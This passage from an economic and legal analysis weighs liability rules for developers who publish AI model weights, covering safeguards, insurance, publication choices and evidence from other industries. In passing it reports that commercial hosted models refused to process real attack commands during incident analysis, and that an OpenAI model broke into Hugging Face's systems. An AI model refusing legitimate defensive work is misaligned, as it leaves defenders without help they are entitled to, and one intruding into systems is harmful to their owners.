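The safeguard example assumes that strong safeguards still prevent 70% of the harm after people modify the model, which is optimistic for hacking. If modifiers undo half of the harm reduction at each level, basic safeguards leave $80 million of harm, strong ones $65 million and maximum ones $60 million. Basic safeguards are then best for society, because harm and safeguard spending total $90 million, against $95 million with strong ones. A strictly liable developer with a 99% share would also choose basic safeguards. If modifiers undo more than three quarters of the harm reduction, even basic safeguards cost more than they save, and liability can reduce the harm only by changing whether the developer publishes.

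Negligence can lead developers to spend on the wrong safeguards if courts do not keep up with the evidence. If a court still required strong safeguards when basic ones would serve society better, a developer with a 99% share of liability would spend $30 million on the strong ones to escape it. Under negligence, a developer saves money with any safeguards the court will accept, whereas under strict liability it saves money only with safeguards that work. For example, if a court accepted refusal training as reasonable care in biology, developers could spend less on filtering the training data, even though filtering gives longer-lasting protection.

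Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues expect safeguards on published weights to fail. In *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (2023), they propose making developers liable for all misuse that causes more than a set level of damage. Ordinary fraud would fall below that threshold and be left to other rules.

Criminals who switch to a rival's model cause a different error. Suppose that half of the harm a developer's safeguards prevent happens anyway with somebody else's weights. Society's figures are the same as when modifiers undo half of the benefit, so basic safeguards are again best. But the developer does not pay for crimes committed with a rival's model, so its own liability still falls as in the original table, and at a 99% share it buys strong safeguards. It spends too much for what society gets, at least until its rivals face the same liability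 and improve their own safeguards. (If the availability of substitutes defeats the victims' claims altogether, the developer spends too little instead.)

### Harms larger than the developer's assets

A developer that could pay for thousands of small thefts may be unable to pay for one disaster. Suppose the $100 million of expected harm comes from a 1% chance each year of a $10 billion loss. Basic safeguards cut the chance to 0.6%, strong ones to 0.3% and maximum ones to 0.2%, so the expected harm at each level is the same as before. A developer worth $2 billion can lose no more than that, so even if it is liable for the entire loss, it expects to pay only $20 million a year with no safeguards, $12 million with basic ones and $6 million with strong ones.

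Those are the same amounts that a rich developer with a 20% share would expect to pay, so this developer buys no safeguards either. It would also break a negligence rule that required strong safeguards. Replacing several liability with joint and several liability would not help, because paying 20% of the loss would already take everything the developer has.

Shavell shows that, in general, care rises gradually with the potentially liable party's wealth under strict liability, but under negligence it jumps to the efficient level at some amount of wealth below the possible loss. Here the developer would comply with the negligence rule only if it had more than about $3.3 billion, and would choose strong safeguards under strict liability only if it had more than about $6.7 billion.

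Shavell assumes that care takes effort rather than money. A developer's safeguards mostly cost money, and victims can't collect what it has spent on them if it goes bankrupt. According to *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, strict liability produces more care than negligence when care costs money, the reverse of Shavell's result. The claim that negligence works better on poor defendants is therefore not enough reason to prefer it.

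Companies can also make themselves judgment-proof on purpose by borrowing heavily, so that lenders have first claim on whatever is left. Che and Spier (2008) favour a rule in *Strategic Judgment Proofing* that ranks victims' claims ahead of any debt above a certain level.

### Insurance

The developer in the disaster example has little reason to insure itself voluntarily. If it bought no safeguards, a fair premium for full cover would be $100 million a year, $80 million of which would pay for losses that victims would otherwise bear. Shavell finds that a company concerned only with its expected costs will never buy such cover, and a cautious one will buy it only if it is rich enough.

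A legislature could make insurance compulsory. If the insurer can observe the developer's safeguards, it will charge $100 million, $60 million, $30 million or $20 million, depending on their level. The developer then faces society's full costs and chooses strong safeguards. But if the insurer can't observe the safeguards, it has to charge the same premium whatever the developer does. Safeguards then save the developer no money, and Shavell's model predicts that the developer will buy none. That may be worse than no insurance, since an uninsured developer at least has its own assets to lose.

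Open weights are easier to insure than a hosted model in one respect: developers take most of the precautions before publication, so an insurer can inspect them once. But that inspection would depend on testing copies modified to be more harmful, and there is no agreed standard for such tests. A widely copied model could also produce thousands of claims at once, the kind of loss insurers find hardest to cover.

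Insurance also cannot make up for a narrow liability rule. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that insurers can regulate an activity only as far as liability for it extends. If several liability limits a developer's share to 20% of the loss, a fair premium is $20 million without safeguards and $6 million with strong ones. The developer will not spend $30 million on safeguards that reduce its premium by $14 million.

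Legislators could instead require developers to hold a minimum amount of assets. Shavell (2005) warns in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that such rules may exclude people who should be allowed to take part. A university laboratory might be able to pay for the harm its model causes in an average year but not keep $10 billion in reserve for the worst year.

### Punitive damages for risks nobody can pay for

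Gabriel Weil's *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, which Ramakrishnan cites, combines strict liability with punitive damages, payments beyond the victim's loss. Weil would charge the developer for the risk of a disaster before one happens by adding punitive damages in cases about smaller harms that arise from the same danger.

Suppose the developer worth $2 billion also faces a 20% chance each year of a smaller incident that it can easily pay for, and that safeguards reduce this chance by the same proportion as they reduce the chance of the disaster. A court adds $400 million in punitive damages for each smaller incident. The developer then expects to pay an extra $80 million a year with no safeguards, $48 million with basic ones and $24 million with strong ones. Adding what it expects to pay for the disaster brings these totals to $100 million, $60 million and $30 million, so strong safeguards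 are again its cheapest choice.

The proposal is logically sound but would be hard for courts to apply. A judge would have to estimate the probability and size of a disaster that has never happened, and decide whether the smaller incident came from the same danger. The theft from the haulage firm, for instance, is no evidence of whether the model could help someone make a pathogen. American courts also generally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few awards of ten or more times the victim's compensation would be constitutional, and $400 million would be 400 times a $1 million loss. Weil's version would probably need legislation, and possibly a change in constitutional law.

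Higher damages work better when victims cannot find the wrongdoer than when the wrongdoer cannot pay, a distinction Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan draw in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*. If half of the victims cannot trace the model that harmed them, doubling the damages for the other half restores the developer's incentive, but only if the developer can pay the larger award.

### When testing creates evidence

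The models so far assume that a developer knows how dangerous its AI model is. In practice, the developer has to assess the danger, and the results may later help a plaintiff. *Operational Agency* (2026) would treat a developer as knowing about any risk that its internal assessments identified. This rule is reasonable once an assessment exists, but it can make a company reluctant to commission one.

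Suppose courts require strong safeguards, and a developer that falls short must pay 99% of the loss of any victim who can prove it. If the developer has tested the model, every victim can use the results as proof. If it has not, only 30% of victims can prove their case, and the developer's effective share of the loss falls to 29.7%. Because that is below one third, the developer spends $10 million on basic safeguards and expects to pay $17.8 million in damages, for a total of $27.8 million. If it had tested the model, it would have bought strong safeguards for $30 million. Avoiding the test therefore saves the developer about $2.2 million a year, plus the cost of the test, but raises the total cost to society from $60 million to $70 million.

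Strict liability reduces this problem but does not remove it. A developer that must pay whether or not it was careless has good reason to learn which safeguards would save it money. But it still has reason not to write down or publish bad results, because they could help victims prove causation or obtain punitive damages.

Courts could treat the failure to test as negligent in itself. The victim would still have to show what the missing test would have found, so courts would also need to presume that the test would have revealed the danger. That presumption would remove the advantage of not testing, though it would be hard on a small laboratory that could not afford an extensive test. Legislators could instead keep test results out of court, as some American states do with hospitals' internal reviews of medical errors. Developers would then test more freely, but victims like the haulage firm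 would lose what is probably their best evidence.

Ramakrishnan does not think changes to liability rules can adequately solve this problem, and wants government bodies or neutral experts to ensure that developers investigate the risks. If the law required the test and an outsider ran it, the results would exist whether or not the developer wanted them. In the example, the developer's share would return to 99%, and strong safeguards would again be its cheapest choice.

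## Predicting whether a developer publishes the weights

The safeguard example assumed that the developer would publish its model. The developer could instead sell access from its own servers, delay publishing the weights, or release nothing. Economists call this a choice of activity level, as distinct from a choice of care. A driver, for example, decides how far to drive as well as how carefully. For a developer, the activity level is close to a yes-or-no decision about each model, because it cannot control how far the weights spread once published.

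Strict liability makes a careful developer weigh the harm its precautions won't prevent when it decides whether to publish, whereas negligence lets it ignore that harm. Economists usually regard this as an advantage of strict liability, because it discourages activities that do more harm than good even when done carefully. But the argument assumes that whoever carries out the activity also receives its benefits, which isn't true of a developer that gives its weights away.

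### Benefits the developer cannot collect

After the OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, Hugging Face's staff had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. They first tried commercial hosted models, which refused to process real attack commands. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) recounts that they finished the job with Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.2, running on their own equipment. The weights were free to download, so Z.ai earned no fee from this use. If a criminal had used the same weights to rob somebody, a court could in principle have ordered Z.ai to pay for the loss.

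This asymmetry matters most for developers that earn the least from a release. *Supporting Openness & Safety* (Slater, 2026) describes a 2025 California law that required operating system providers to ask for users' ages. Open-source groups warned that smaller projects, some run by volunteers, might have to stop serving the state. Legislators then excluded systems whose licences let anyone copy, redistribute and modify them. The law required providers to build something rather than making them liable for harm, and the groups only predicted withdrawals. But a volunteer who earns nothing from a release has little reason to accept any legal risk for it.

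### What each rule leads the developer to do

Suppose that open release is worth $60 million a year to the developer in the safeguard example, through reputation and sales of related services, and $60 million a year to other people. Hosting the model is worth $25 million a year to the developer and $10 million to others, after all costs, including any harm done through the hosted version. Neither releasing nor hosting the model is worth zero to everyone. Before counting safeguards and misuse, open release is therefore worth $35 million a year more than hosting to the developer and $50 million more to everyone else.

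The value of a release to society is its total benefit of $120 million minus the cost of safeguards and the remaining harm. Open release is worth $20 million with no safeguards, $50 million with basic ones, $60 million with strong ones and $45 million with maximum ones. Hosting is worth $35 million, so open release with strong safeguards is the best outcome.

But the developer counts only its own benefits, the cost of its safeguards and its share of the harm. The table compares a 20% share, as under several liability, with a 99% share, as under joint and several liability. The negligence rule again requires strong safeguards. All figures are in millions of dollars a year.

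| Rule and share | Developer's best result from publishing | From hosting | What it does | Value to society | Value if others gain only 30 from open release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, 20% | 40, with no safeguards | 25 | Publishes without safeguards | 20 | −10 |
| Strict liability, 99% | 0.3, with strong safeguards | 25 | Hosts | 35 | 35 |
| Negligence, 20% | 40, with no safeguards | 25 | Publishes without safeguards | 20 | −10 |
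| Negligence, 99% | 30, with strong safeguards | 25 | Publishes with strong safeguards | 60 | 30 |

When the developer bears 20% of the liability, the choice between strict liability and negligence makes no difference, because paying damages costs the developer less than safeguards under both rules.

With a 99% share of damages under strict liability, the developer would spend almost all of its $60 million on strong safeguards and damages. It therefore hosts the model instead of publishing the weights, even though publishing them would be worth $25 million more to society.

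A negligence rule with the same liability share produces the best outcome, partly because two of the developer's omissions happen to counteract each other. The developer ignores the $30 million of harm that strong safeguards fail to prevent, which makes it too willing to publish, but it also ignores the extra $50 million that others gain from publication, which makes it too reluctant.

The result is also fragile, because the developer prefers publishing to hosting by only $5 million. If it buys strong safeguards but thinks there is a one-in-five chance that a court will call it careless anyway, it expects to pay about $5.9 million in damages, and hosting becomes the better choice. Any chance above roughly one in six has the same effect. Without an agreed standard for testing worsened copies, a developer could reasonably fear odds that high.

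Strict liability does better at a moderate share than at a very high one. At a share between 25% and about 42%, the developer publishes with basic safeguards, which is worth $50 million to society. A legislature could aim for that range, but it would need to know the developer's costs and benefits in detail. Or it could keep the 99% share and pay the developer to publish. A subsidy of $25 million a year would be just enough to make the developer publish. A subsidy equal to what others gain from publication over hosting would also lead to the right choice if that gain were much smaller, provided somebody could measure the gain.

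A developer that delays publication hosts the model first and publishes the weights later. If it publishes after six months, its return for the year is half a year's return from each option, which can't be more than a full year's return from the better one. Delay is therefore worthwhile only if something useful happens in the meantime, such as network defenders fixing the flaws that the model can exploit.

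### When hosting is the better outcome

Now suppose open release is worth only $30 million to others. Publication with strong safeguards is then worth $30 million to society, $5 million less than hosting. The developer makes the same decisions as before because it never counted the benefits to others. Negligence at a 99% share, which previously gave the best result, now leads to a release that is worse for society than hosting. Strict liability at 99% now gives the best result.

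With strong safeguards, the cost of the safeguards plus the remaining harm equals the developer's own $60 million benefit. The net value to society is therefore whatever other people gain, and publication is better for society than hosting if that gain exceeds $35 million. Nobody has measured this gain well enough to say whether a real release would exceed such a threshold.

The value of released weights is hard to measure, partly because they have no price and nobody can count the copies. Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou faced a similar problem with conventional open-source software in 2024. They estimated that rewriting widely used packages once would cost about $4 billion, and that the cost would be about $8.8 trillion if every company that used the packages had to write its own. Commey reports a narrower figure from Meta, which said that running its Llama 3.1 405B model cost developers roughly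 half as much as using GPT-4o, a hosted model from OpenAI. That figure covers only the saving for people who would otherwise have bought the hosted model, and omits any benefit to people who would have gone without.

Hosting is also better for society when safeguards do not last. If modifiers undo half of the harm reduction, publication is worth at most $30 million to society, even if others gain the full $60 million, while hosting is worth $35 million. A negligence rule that still required strong safeguards would lead the developer to publish anyway. To prevent this, a court would have to treat publication itself as the breach, as the Pennsylvania court did with the sale of a drug too harmful for anyone to use. Buying safeguards would then no longer protect the developer from liability, and at a 99% share it would host.

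Substitutes, by contrast, favor publication. Suppose half of the harm the developer prevents through safeguards or hosting happens anyway with a rival's weights. Hosting then prevents only $50 million of the original $100 million of harm. If lawful users can also turn to the rival to recover half of what they lose under hosting, hosting is worth $10 million to society, compared with $30 million for publication with basic safeguards.

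### A model of rules that reward openness

*A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) describes a developer that makes a general-purpose model and a specialist company that adapts it to a particular use. The developer chooses how open the model will be, on a scale from 0 to 1. A regulator has set a minimum openness, θ, and models below it incur a penalty, p. This loosely represents the European Union's AI Act, which exempts some open-source models from documentation duties that closed models must meet.

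If the developer keeps the model closed, it can charge for access but must pay to run the servers. If it releases the weights, it gives up most of that revenue and gains reputation, which Qiu and colleagues write as ε. The specialist can improve an open model more cheaply but has to pay to run it. Before the developer chooses, the two companies bargain over δ, the developer's share of the revenue from the closed version.

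If α₀ is the model's performance before the specialist's work, α₁ its performance afterwards, and c the running cost per unit of performance, the developer will meet the openness standard only if

p > θ[(δ − ε − c)α₁ + α₀].

The term in round brackets is the revenue share that the developer gives up by opening the model, minus the reputation it gains and the running costs it saves. The α₀ at the end is the cost of documenting and releasing the model, which rises with the model's performance. For a given model and revenue share, doubling the required openness doubles the penalty needed to enforce it.

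The right penalty can make both companies better off when the model is weak, because the specialist improves the model and the bargain gives the developer a larger share of the revenue. For a strong model, an effective rule transfers money from the developer to the specialist. If the penalty is too low for the standard, the developer pays it and keeps the model closed. If the penalty and the standard are both very high, the developer withdraws the model. Even without regulation, developers in this economic model tend to close their best systems and open weaker ones.

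Qiu and colleagues leave out misuse and tort liability, and mostly assume that more openness is good. But their condition suggests that if publication exposed the developer to damages, the penalty on closed models would have to be larger by the expected damages, which are $29.7 million in the example under strict liability at a 99% share. A legislature that excused open models from paperwork while making their developers pay for misuse would encourage publication with one rule and discourage it with the other. The European exemption also gives little help to the strongest models because it does not cover frontier models, as Constantin (2026) notes in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*.

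### A model of who has to wait

Commey models publication from society's side, including misuse, and compares four policies: hosting, early access for selected defenders followed by publication, immediate publication with safeguards, and immediate publication with almost no safeguards. The model separates sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised gangs, from opportunists who use whatever is easy to get. It also includes defenders, such as the many maintainers of open-source software.

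If the developer withholds its weights, sophisticated attackers and defenders both look for a substitute. Either group may, for example, buy access through a middleman or find a foreign model, and attackers may also steal the weights. Commey assumes that each group's chance of success stays constant over time. In the baseline case, attackers need 1.05 years on average and defenders 1.43 years. After one year, attackers have a 61% chance of having found a substitute and defenders a 50% chance. Immediate publication therefore raises the chance of having either the model or a substitute at that point by 39 percentage points for attackers and 50 for defenders.

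The conclusion reverses if defenders find substitutes faster. In one of Commey's examples, publication adds almost four times as much to attackers' capability as to defenders'. The conclusion can also reverse if the model is much more useful for attack than for defence.

Commey assumes that opportunists, such as the criminal in the haulage case, have almost no other way to get the ability, so they gain the most from publication. This assumption fits the first release of a new hacking ability better than the tenth, because by the tenth an opportunist can download another developer's model. Commey's baseline also assumes that removable safeguards deter 62% of opportunistic misuse, which seems high for hacking if hobbyists repost copies with the safeguards removed.

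In the baseline, the best policy is to give selected defenders access for 1.72 years before publication. Immediate publication with safeguards comes a close second and hosting third. Commey then varied thirteen of the assumptions across 2,048 combinations:

| Policy | Share of combinations in which it does best |
|---|---|
| Immediate publication with safeguards | 43.6% |
| Defenders first, then publication | 31.3% |
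| Hosting | 18.3% |
| Immediate publication with almost no safeguards | 6.8% |

Commey chose the ranges for illustration rather than estimating them from data, so these figures are not probabilities. With wider ranges, safeguarded publication wins in 33.4% of combinations and hosting in 32.3%. The results also depend heavily on the size of the benefits from access. Hosting wins in 31.5% of combinations when those benefits are in the lowest quarter of their range, but in only 6.5% when they are in the highest quarter.

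Commey also gives a formula for the chance that a selected defender puts protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy at rate μ, attackers find substitutes at rate λ, and the period of early access lasts τ years, the chance is

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

With Commey's baseline rates of 2.5 and 0.95, a year of early access gives a 70% chance of success, while Z.ai's two-week delay of GLM-5.3 would give about 9%. The rates are illustrative, and a well-prepared security team might be much faster, but the calculation supports the suspicion that two weeks is too short.

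Commey's χ, the share of harm that the developer bears, is the developer's effective share. But the formal results concern what is best for society, not what a developer would choose at a given χ. Commey discusses private choices informally and expects errors in both directions. A company may keep a model closed to protect its subscription revenue, or open one to establish a standard while third parties suffer the misuse.

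### Ways round the rule

If no victim can collect damages from a developer, its effective share is close to zero. In the example, such a developer would publish without safeguards under any of the four rules, because doing so is worth $60 million to it and hosting is worth only $25 million.

The simplest case is a developer in another country. An American victim needs a court with jurisdiction over the developer, and posting a file that anyone can download may not be enough to establish it. In *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011), the US Supreme Court held that a worker injured by a machine in New Jersey could not sue its English manufacturer there. The manufacturer had sought American customers through a distributor but had not targeted New Jersey specifically.

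A victim who wins a US judgment against a Chinese developer must then collect it. The United States and China have no treaty on enforcing each other's civil judgments. Chinese courts can enforce US judgments on the basis of reciprocity, as a Wuhan court did with a California judgment in 2017, but a victim cannot count on it. Chinese judges may also refuse to enforce the part of an award that exceeds the actual loss, which would undermine Weil's proposal for punitive damages. A large Chinese company with customers or property in the United States is easier to collect from than a small laboratory without either.

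Liability that applies only to domestic developers may change where people get their models more than whether they get them. In *Responsibility follows control*, Buytaert would block a release only if doing so meaningfully reduced the danger, and not if people would get the model from another country or channel instead. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, in *Unbundling AI Openness*, warn that restricting American open models would help Chinese competitors such as DeepSeek. Commey adds that American controls on chip exports may slow the training of future Chinese models but cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing one it has already trained.

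This objection is strong when the foreign model is about as capable and as easy to misuse, but weaker when the domestic developer is ahead, because withholding the weights then at least delays criminals. It also doesn't show that domestic developers should escape liability for careless releases, since a person harmed through misuse of a domestic model has still suffered a loss. A legislature could partly close the gap by putting duties on domestic companies that distribute or run foreign weights. Nobel and colleagues propose a "duty to inquire" for users, who might face greater liability if they ignored documented risks. That could make a hospital more careful about which model it installs, but it wouldn't deter criminals.

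A domestic developer can try to limit its exposure by publishing through a subsidiary with few assets. If the subsidiary has only $5 million to lose each year, the group makes $55 million from publishing without safeguards, even under strict liability at a 99% share, so every rule in the table leads to the worst outcome. Courts do not automatically hold the owner of such a subsidiary liable. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a pedestrian hit by a taxi sued the owner of ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. New York's highest court held that splitting the business this way was not enough to make the owner personally liable.

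The arrangement is less reliable if the parent company trained the model, paid for the tests and decided when to publish. A victim could then sue the parent for its own carelessness, without asking the court to disregard the subsidiary. To counter the arrangement, a drafter could extend liability to anyone who controls the decision to publish, or require whoever publishes to carry insurance.

Anonymous release avoids liability more completely, but a company that hides its name loses most of the benefit of publishing, because it gains no reputation and can't easily sell support. In the example, the developer would have to keep more than $25 million of its $60 million benefit for anonymous publication to beat hosting. This makes anonymous release more attractive to hobbyists, people with political motives and thieves than to companies. In 2023, somebody posted the weights of Meta's first Llama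 model on an internet forum after Meta had shared them with approved researchers.

### What developers have said and done

Developers moved both toward and away from publishing weights in 2025 and 2026. DeepSeek published its R1 model in January 2025 under the permissive MIT licence. OpenAI published gpt-oss that August, after its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the company might have been "on the wrong side of history" about open models. The Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, offering it first as a hosted service and publishing the weights eleven days later. Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 specialised chips, so many people who can download the model cannot use it at full scale.

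Kimi K3 rivalled leading American models, and reports followed that US officials might ban American companies from using Chinese open weights. On 24 July, technology companies published an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reads it as a response to a possible ban or limit. The letter argues that open weights lower costs, increase competition, and give customers control of their data. The signatories admit that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace. They still oppose a ban, partly because defenders need models as capable as the attackers' models, and ask governments to avoid "premature restrictions".

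Twenty-five companies signed the letter at first, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not, according to Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*. OpenAI and Google signed later, but Anthropic has not. Microsoft eventually counted more than 270 signatories. The letter does not mention liability, so it is poor evidence of how the signatories would respond to a rule that made them pay for misuse. It also does not measure what others gain from open weights. EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* notes that the letter contains arguments, not reports of realised savings.

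Many signatories have a commercial interest in open weights. Shepard (2026) notes that wider use of open models could increase sales of chips from companies like Nvidia. Companies that rent out computing power may gain in the same way. A developer with such a business collects more of the benefit of its releases, so it is harder to deter. If the developer in the example gained $90 million from publishing instead of $60 million, it would publish with strong safeguards even under strict liability at a 99% share. Heavy liability could therefore drive out universities and small laboratories and leave open release mainly to companies that sell something alongside it.

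Anthropic's stated concern is security. In *Our position on open-weights models*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), denies ever having sought a ban and calls open weights without dangerous capabilities "a public good". According to *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026), he also wrote that it is "difficult to apply guardrails" to open-weights models or monitor their use, and that all models, open or closed, should undergo mandatory safety testing. Some critics had accused Anthropic of trying to protect its business, which depends on selling access to hosted models. Both motives could be real, and either would lead the company to keep its best weights private.

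Meta's recent decisions are just as hard to attribute to one motive. In September 2026 it would not say whether it would publish Muse Spark 1.3. In October it released the weights of an 816-billion-parameter model, described in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (Meta, 2026). According to *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* (Chen, 2026), Meta said it had given the model extra safety training and that the model met the thresholds of its internal risk framework. But Meta withheld a stronger model, Muse Wonder. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, cited security and performance.

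Qiu and colleagues predict that commercial motives alone would lead a company to publish its weaker model and keep the stronger one. A company worried about security or lawsuits would do the same if the stronger model were more dangerous. The timing gives some reason to doubt that liability was the main cause. OpenAI returned to open release in 2025 and Meta did so in 2026, although no American court had decided in the meantime whether an open-weight developer must pay for a stranger's misuse. Companies could still have acted on their expectations about future rulings, and they have little reason to discuss those expectations in public.

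*A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI*, by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, makes the most explicit argument about liability. It contends that developers will be less likely to open-source their tools if they are liable for what users do with them. It proposes presuming that users are responsible for what they prompt a model to produce, and making any developer found at fault severally liable. The firm, which also signed the July letter, invests in start-ups that would benefit from these rules, and it offers no data on how many releases liability would prevent.

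In the example, several liability leads the developer to publish, as a16z says it would, but without safeguards. Society gets $20 million of value instead of the $60 million it would get from negligence with joint and several liability. The firm's better argument is that start-ups cannot afford large judgments for harm they only partly caused. A start-up that fears bankruptcy might host its model or abandon it even after taking reasonable care, especially if it doubts that a court would find its care reasonable.

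Developers gave similar warnings about California's SB 1047 in 2024, but the governor vetoed the bill, so nobody learned whether they would have withheld their weights. Suppliers of materials for medical implants did leave their market, and they blamed the risk of lawsuits.

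## What happened when liability rules changed in other industries

Nobody has measured how liability rules affect the release of open-weight models. The nearest evidence comes from industries where the rules changed, or the risk of lawsuits suddenly rose, while similar businesses or neighbouring states were unaffected. Implant suppliers are the best-documented case of withdrawal. The main studies of dividing damages seem at first to contradict the theory.

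### The suppliers that stopped selling to implant makers

In the 1980s, Vitek was the leading American maker of artificial jaw joints. Each joint contained about five cents' worth of raw material from the chemical company DuPont, which earned a few thousand dollars in total from the product. Surgeons then found that the joints were breaking up inside patients. Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, so patients sued DuPont instead. *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) reports 651 lawsuits by 1,605 patients and spouses. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost more than $40 million.

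DuPont was sued even though it had told its customers that its materials were not made for medical use and that they should rely on their own medical judgement, and even though the common law generally protects suppliers of sound raw materials. After these suits, and similar ones against suppliers of silicone for breast implants, DuPont refused to supply makers of permanent implants. Dow Chemical and Dow Corning stopped supplying them in 1992. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers said they were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly for fear of lawsuits. Many of the others wanted buyers to promise to cover their legal losses and to prove they could afford to.

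Galasso and Luo measured the effect on innovation by comparing patenting from 1985 to 1995 in implant fields, where at least 80% of patents concerned implants, and in other medical device fields. They left out jaw and breast implants because the failures of those products might themselves have discouraged research. After 1990, implant patenting fell by 36% relative to the other fields. It also fell among American firms relative to foreign ones, which could buy from foreign suppliers more easily. A general loss of faith in implants should have hurt both groups of firms, so this difference supports the view that the shortage of materials caused the decline. In the version published in 2022, they found no significant effect on patenting by the polymer makers, so most of the lost innovation was at companies that had nothing to do with the original failures.

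The study's main weakness is that a fall in patents does not show whether society was worse off. Galasso and Luo estimate that the missing devices would have been worth at least $4.1 billion a year, but do not subtract the injuries some of those devices might have caused.

The DuPont episode supports the prediction that a developer will withhold its weights if it gains little from releasing them and could face large claims. It also suggests that developers may do so even if they expect to win in court, since DuPont's problem was the cost of defending itself. A negligence rule that eventually clears careful developers may therefore not reassure a small laboratory unless judges can dismiss weak claims early.

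The comparison is imperfect in two ways that affect the size of the loss. DuPont could leave one small market and keep selling the same materials to everyone else. A developer cannot publish weights and keep them from criminals, so withdrawal would affect all users of the weights. However, the developer could still offer the model from its own servers, while some implant makers had no other source of materials.

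Congress responded in 1998 with the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act, which exempted material suppliers from liability if they took no part in designing or producing the implants. Implant patenting recovered relative to patenting of other devices four to five years later. Galasso and Luo call this analysis illustrative, and such a slow recovery could have had other causes. The Act is also an awkward model for AI legislation because patients could still sue the implant maker, often a solvent company, while a similar exemption for open-weight developers would often leave victims with only the misuser to sue.

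Other research gives less reason to expect liability to suppress innovation. Viscusi and Moore found in 1993 that large American firms with higher liability insurance costs tended to spend more on research, though the correlation does not prove that liability was the reason. In 2017, Galasso and Luo found that medical device patenting fell in states that reduced doctors' exposure to malpractice suits. They argue that doctors who fear lawsuits want devices that reduce the risk of injury. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, their later paper on lawsuits over devices, found fewer new products in the affected categories but no slowdown in firms' patenting, and some sign that firms developed safer devices.

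The implant suppliers were unusual because they had a tiny stake in a market whose risks were hard to predict and whose smaller companies could go bankrupt. Galasso and Luo name AI as a field where the same thing could happen. University laboratories and volunteers most closely resemble those suppliers.

### Births after states limited joint and several liability

The two main studies found that harm fell when American states limited joint and several liability. It should have risen if other industries worked like the safeguard example, in which a developer that bears 99% of the loss buys strong safeguards and one that bears 20% buys none.

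Currie and MacLeod (2006), in *First Do No Harm?*, examined a 10% sample of birth certificates from 1989 to 2001 in American states that had changed their tort laws. They compared births in the same counties under different rules, allowing for each state's own trend. They counted a limit on joint and several liability only if a defendant had to be at least 50% responsible before owing the full damages. Such limits reduced Caesarean deliveries by about 7%. They also led to 13% fewer complications of the kind that better care might prevent. The limits had no effect on complications that a doctor can rarely prevent, such as a baby lying feet first, or on scores of newborn health. This is roughly the pattern one would expect if doctors had become more careful.

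Currie and MacLeod explain the result by looking at who paid before the change. If a nurse shared the blame for a doctor's mistake, the patient could collect the full damages from the nurse's employer, usually the hospital. Once the law limited this, the patient's lawyer had more reason to pursue the doctor. The doctor's insurer would normally pay, and it did not base premiums on the individual doctor's record. But any malpractice payment was recorded in a federal database that hospitals could search, so a claim could still damage the doctor's career.

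Some state courts later struck down these laws, which provided another test. After such a ruling, the old rule can also apply to births that took place while the law was in force, so a doctor who expects the ruling has reason to act as if the old rule were already back. Preventable complications did rise in the 12 months before courts struck down limits on joint and several liability. That fits the explanation, but it assumes that doctors, or at least their hospitals, were following the constitutional litigation closely.

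*Evaluative reports on medical malpractice policies in obstetrics* describes a study by Iizuka of hospital records from 1994 to 2007, which also found fewer preventable complications after states limited joint and several liability. The two studies cover overlapping years, so they are not fully independent.

The result is hard to apply to open weights mainly because both defendants were easy to find. The patient knew the hospital and could identify the doctor, and both defendants cared about being sued. The study supports the prediction that a party takes more care when it bears more of the liability, but it provides little evidence about the effect of moving liability from a developer to a criminal whom nobody can find.

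### Accidental deaths and the reluctant witness

In *Accidental Death and the Rule of Joint and Several Liability*, Carvell, Currie and MacLeod (2009) looked for the same effect outside medicine, using every American death certificate from 1981 to 2004. They left out road deaths, which many other laws affect, and drug overdoses, which rarely lead to lawsuits. This left deaths from causes such as falls, drownings and fires. They compared changes in these deaths in states that limited joint and several liability with changes over the same years in states that did not.

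Deaths fell by 2.8% to 3.4% after the limits, depending on which other legal changes the researchers allowed for. If every state had adopted the limits, roughly 1,400 to 1,700 fewer people would have died each year. The effect was concentrated among young children and people over 65, with little sign of it among people of working age. It also grew over time, from about 2% for laws less than two years old to about 4.6% for those more than five years old.

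Carvell and colleagues suggest that several liability could also deter people who cannot pay damages. Under several liability, a wealthy defendant can reduce what it owes by showing that someone else was also at fault, so it has a reason to bring that person into the case even if they have no money. A penniless contractor who left a staircase unsafe may then have to give evidence and appear in court, and the prospect of that time and trouble might make contractors more careful. However, the researchers inferred this mechanism from the fall in deaths, and the death certificates do not record who appeared in court.

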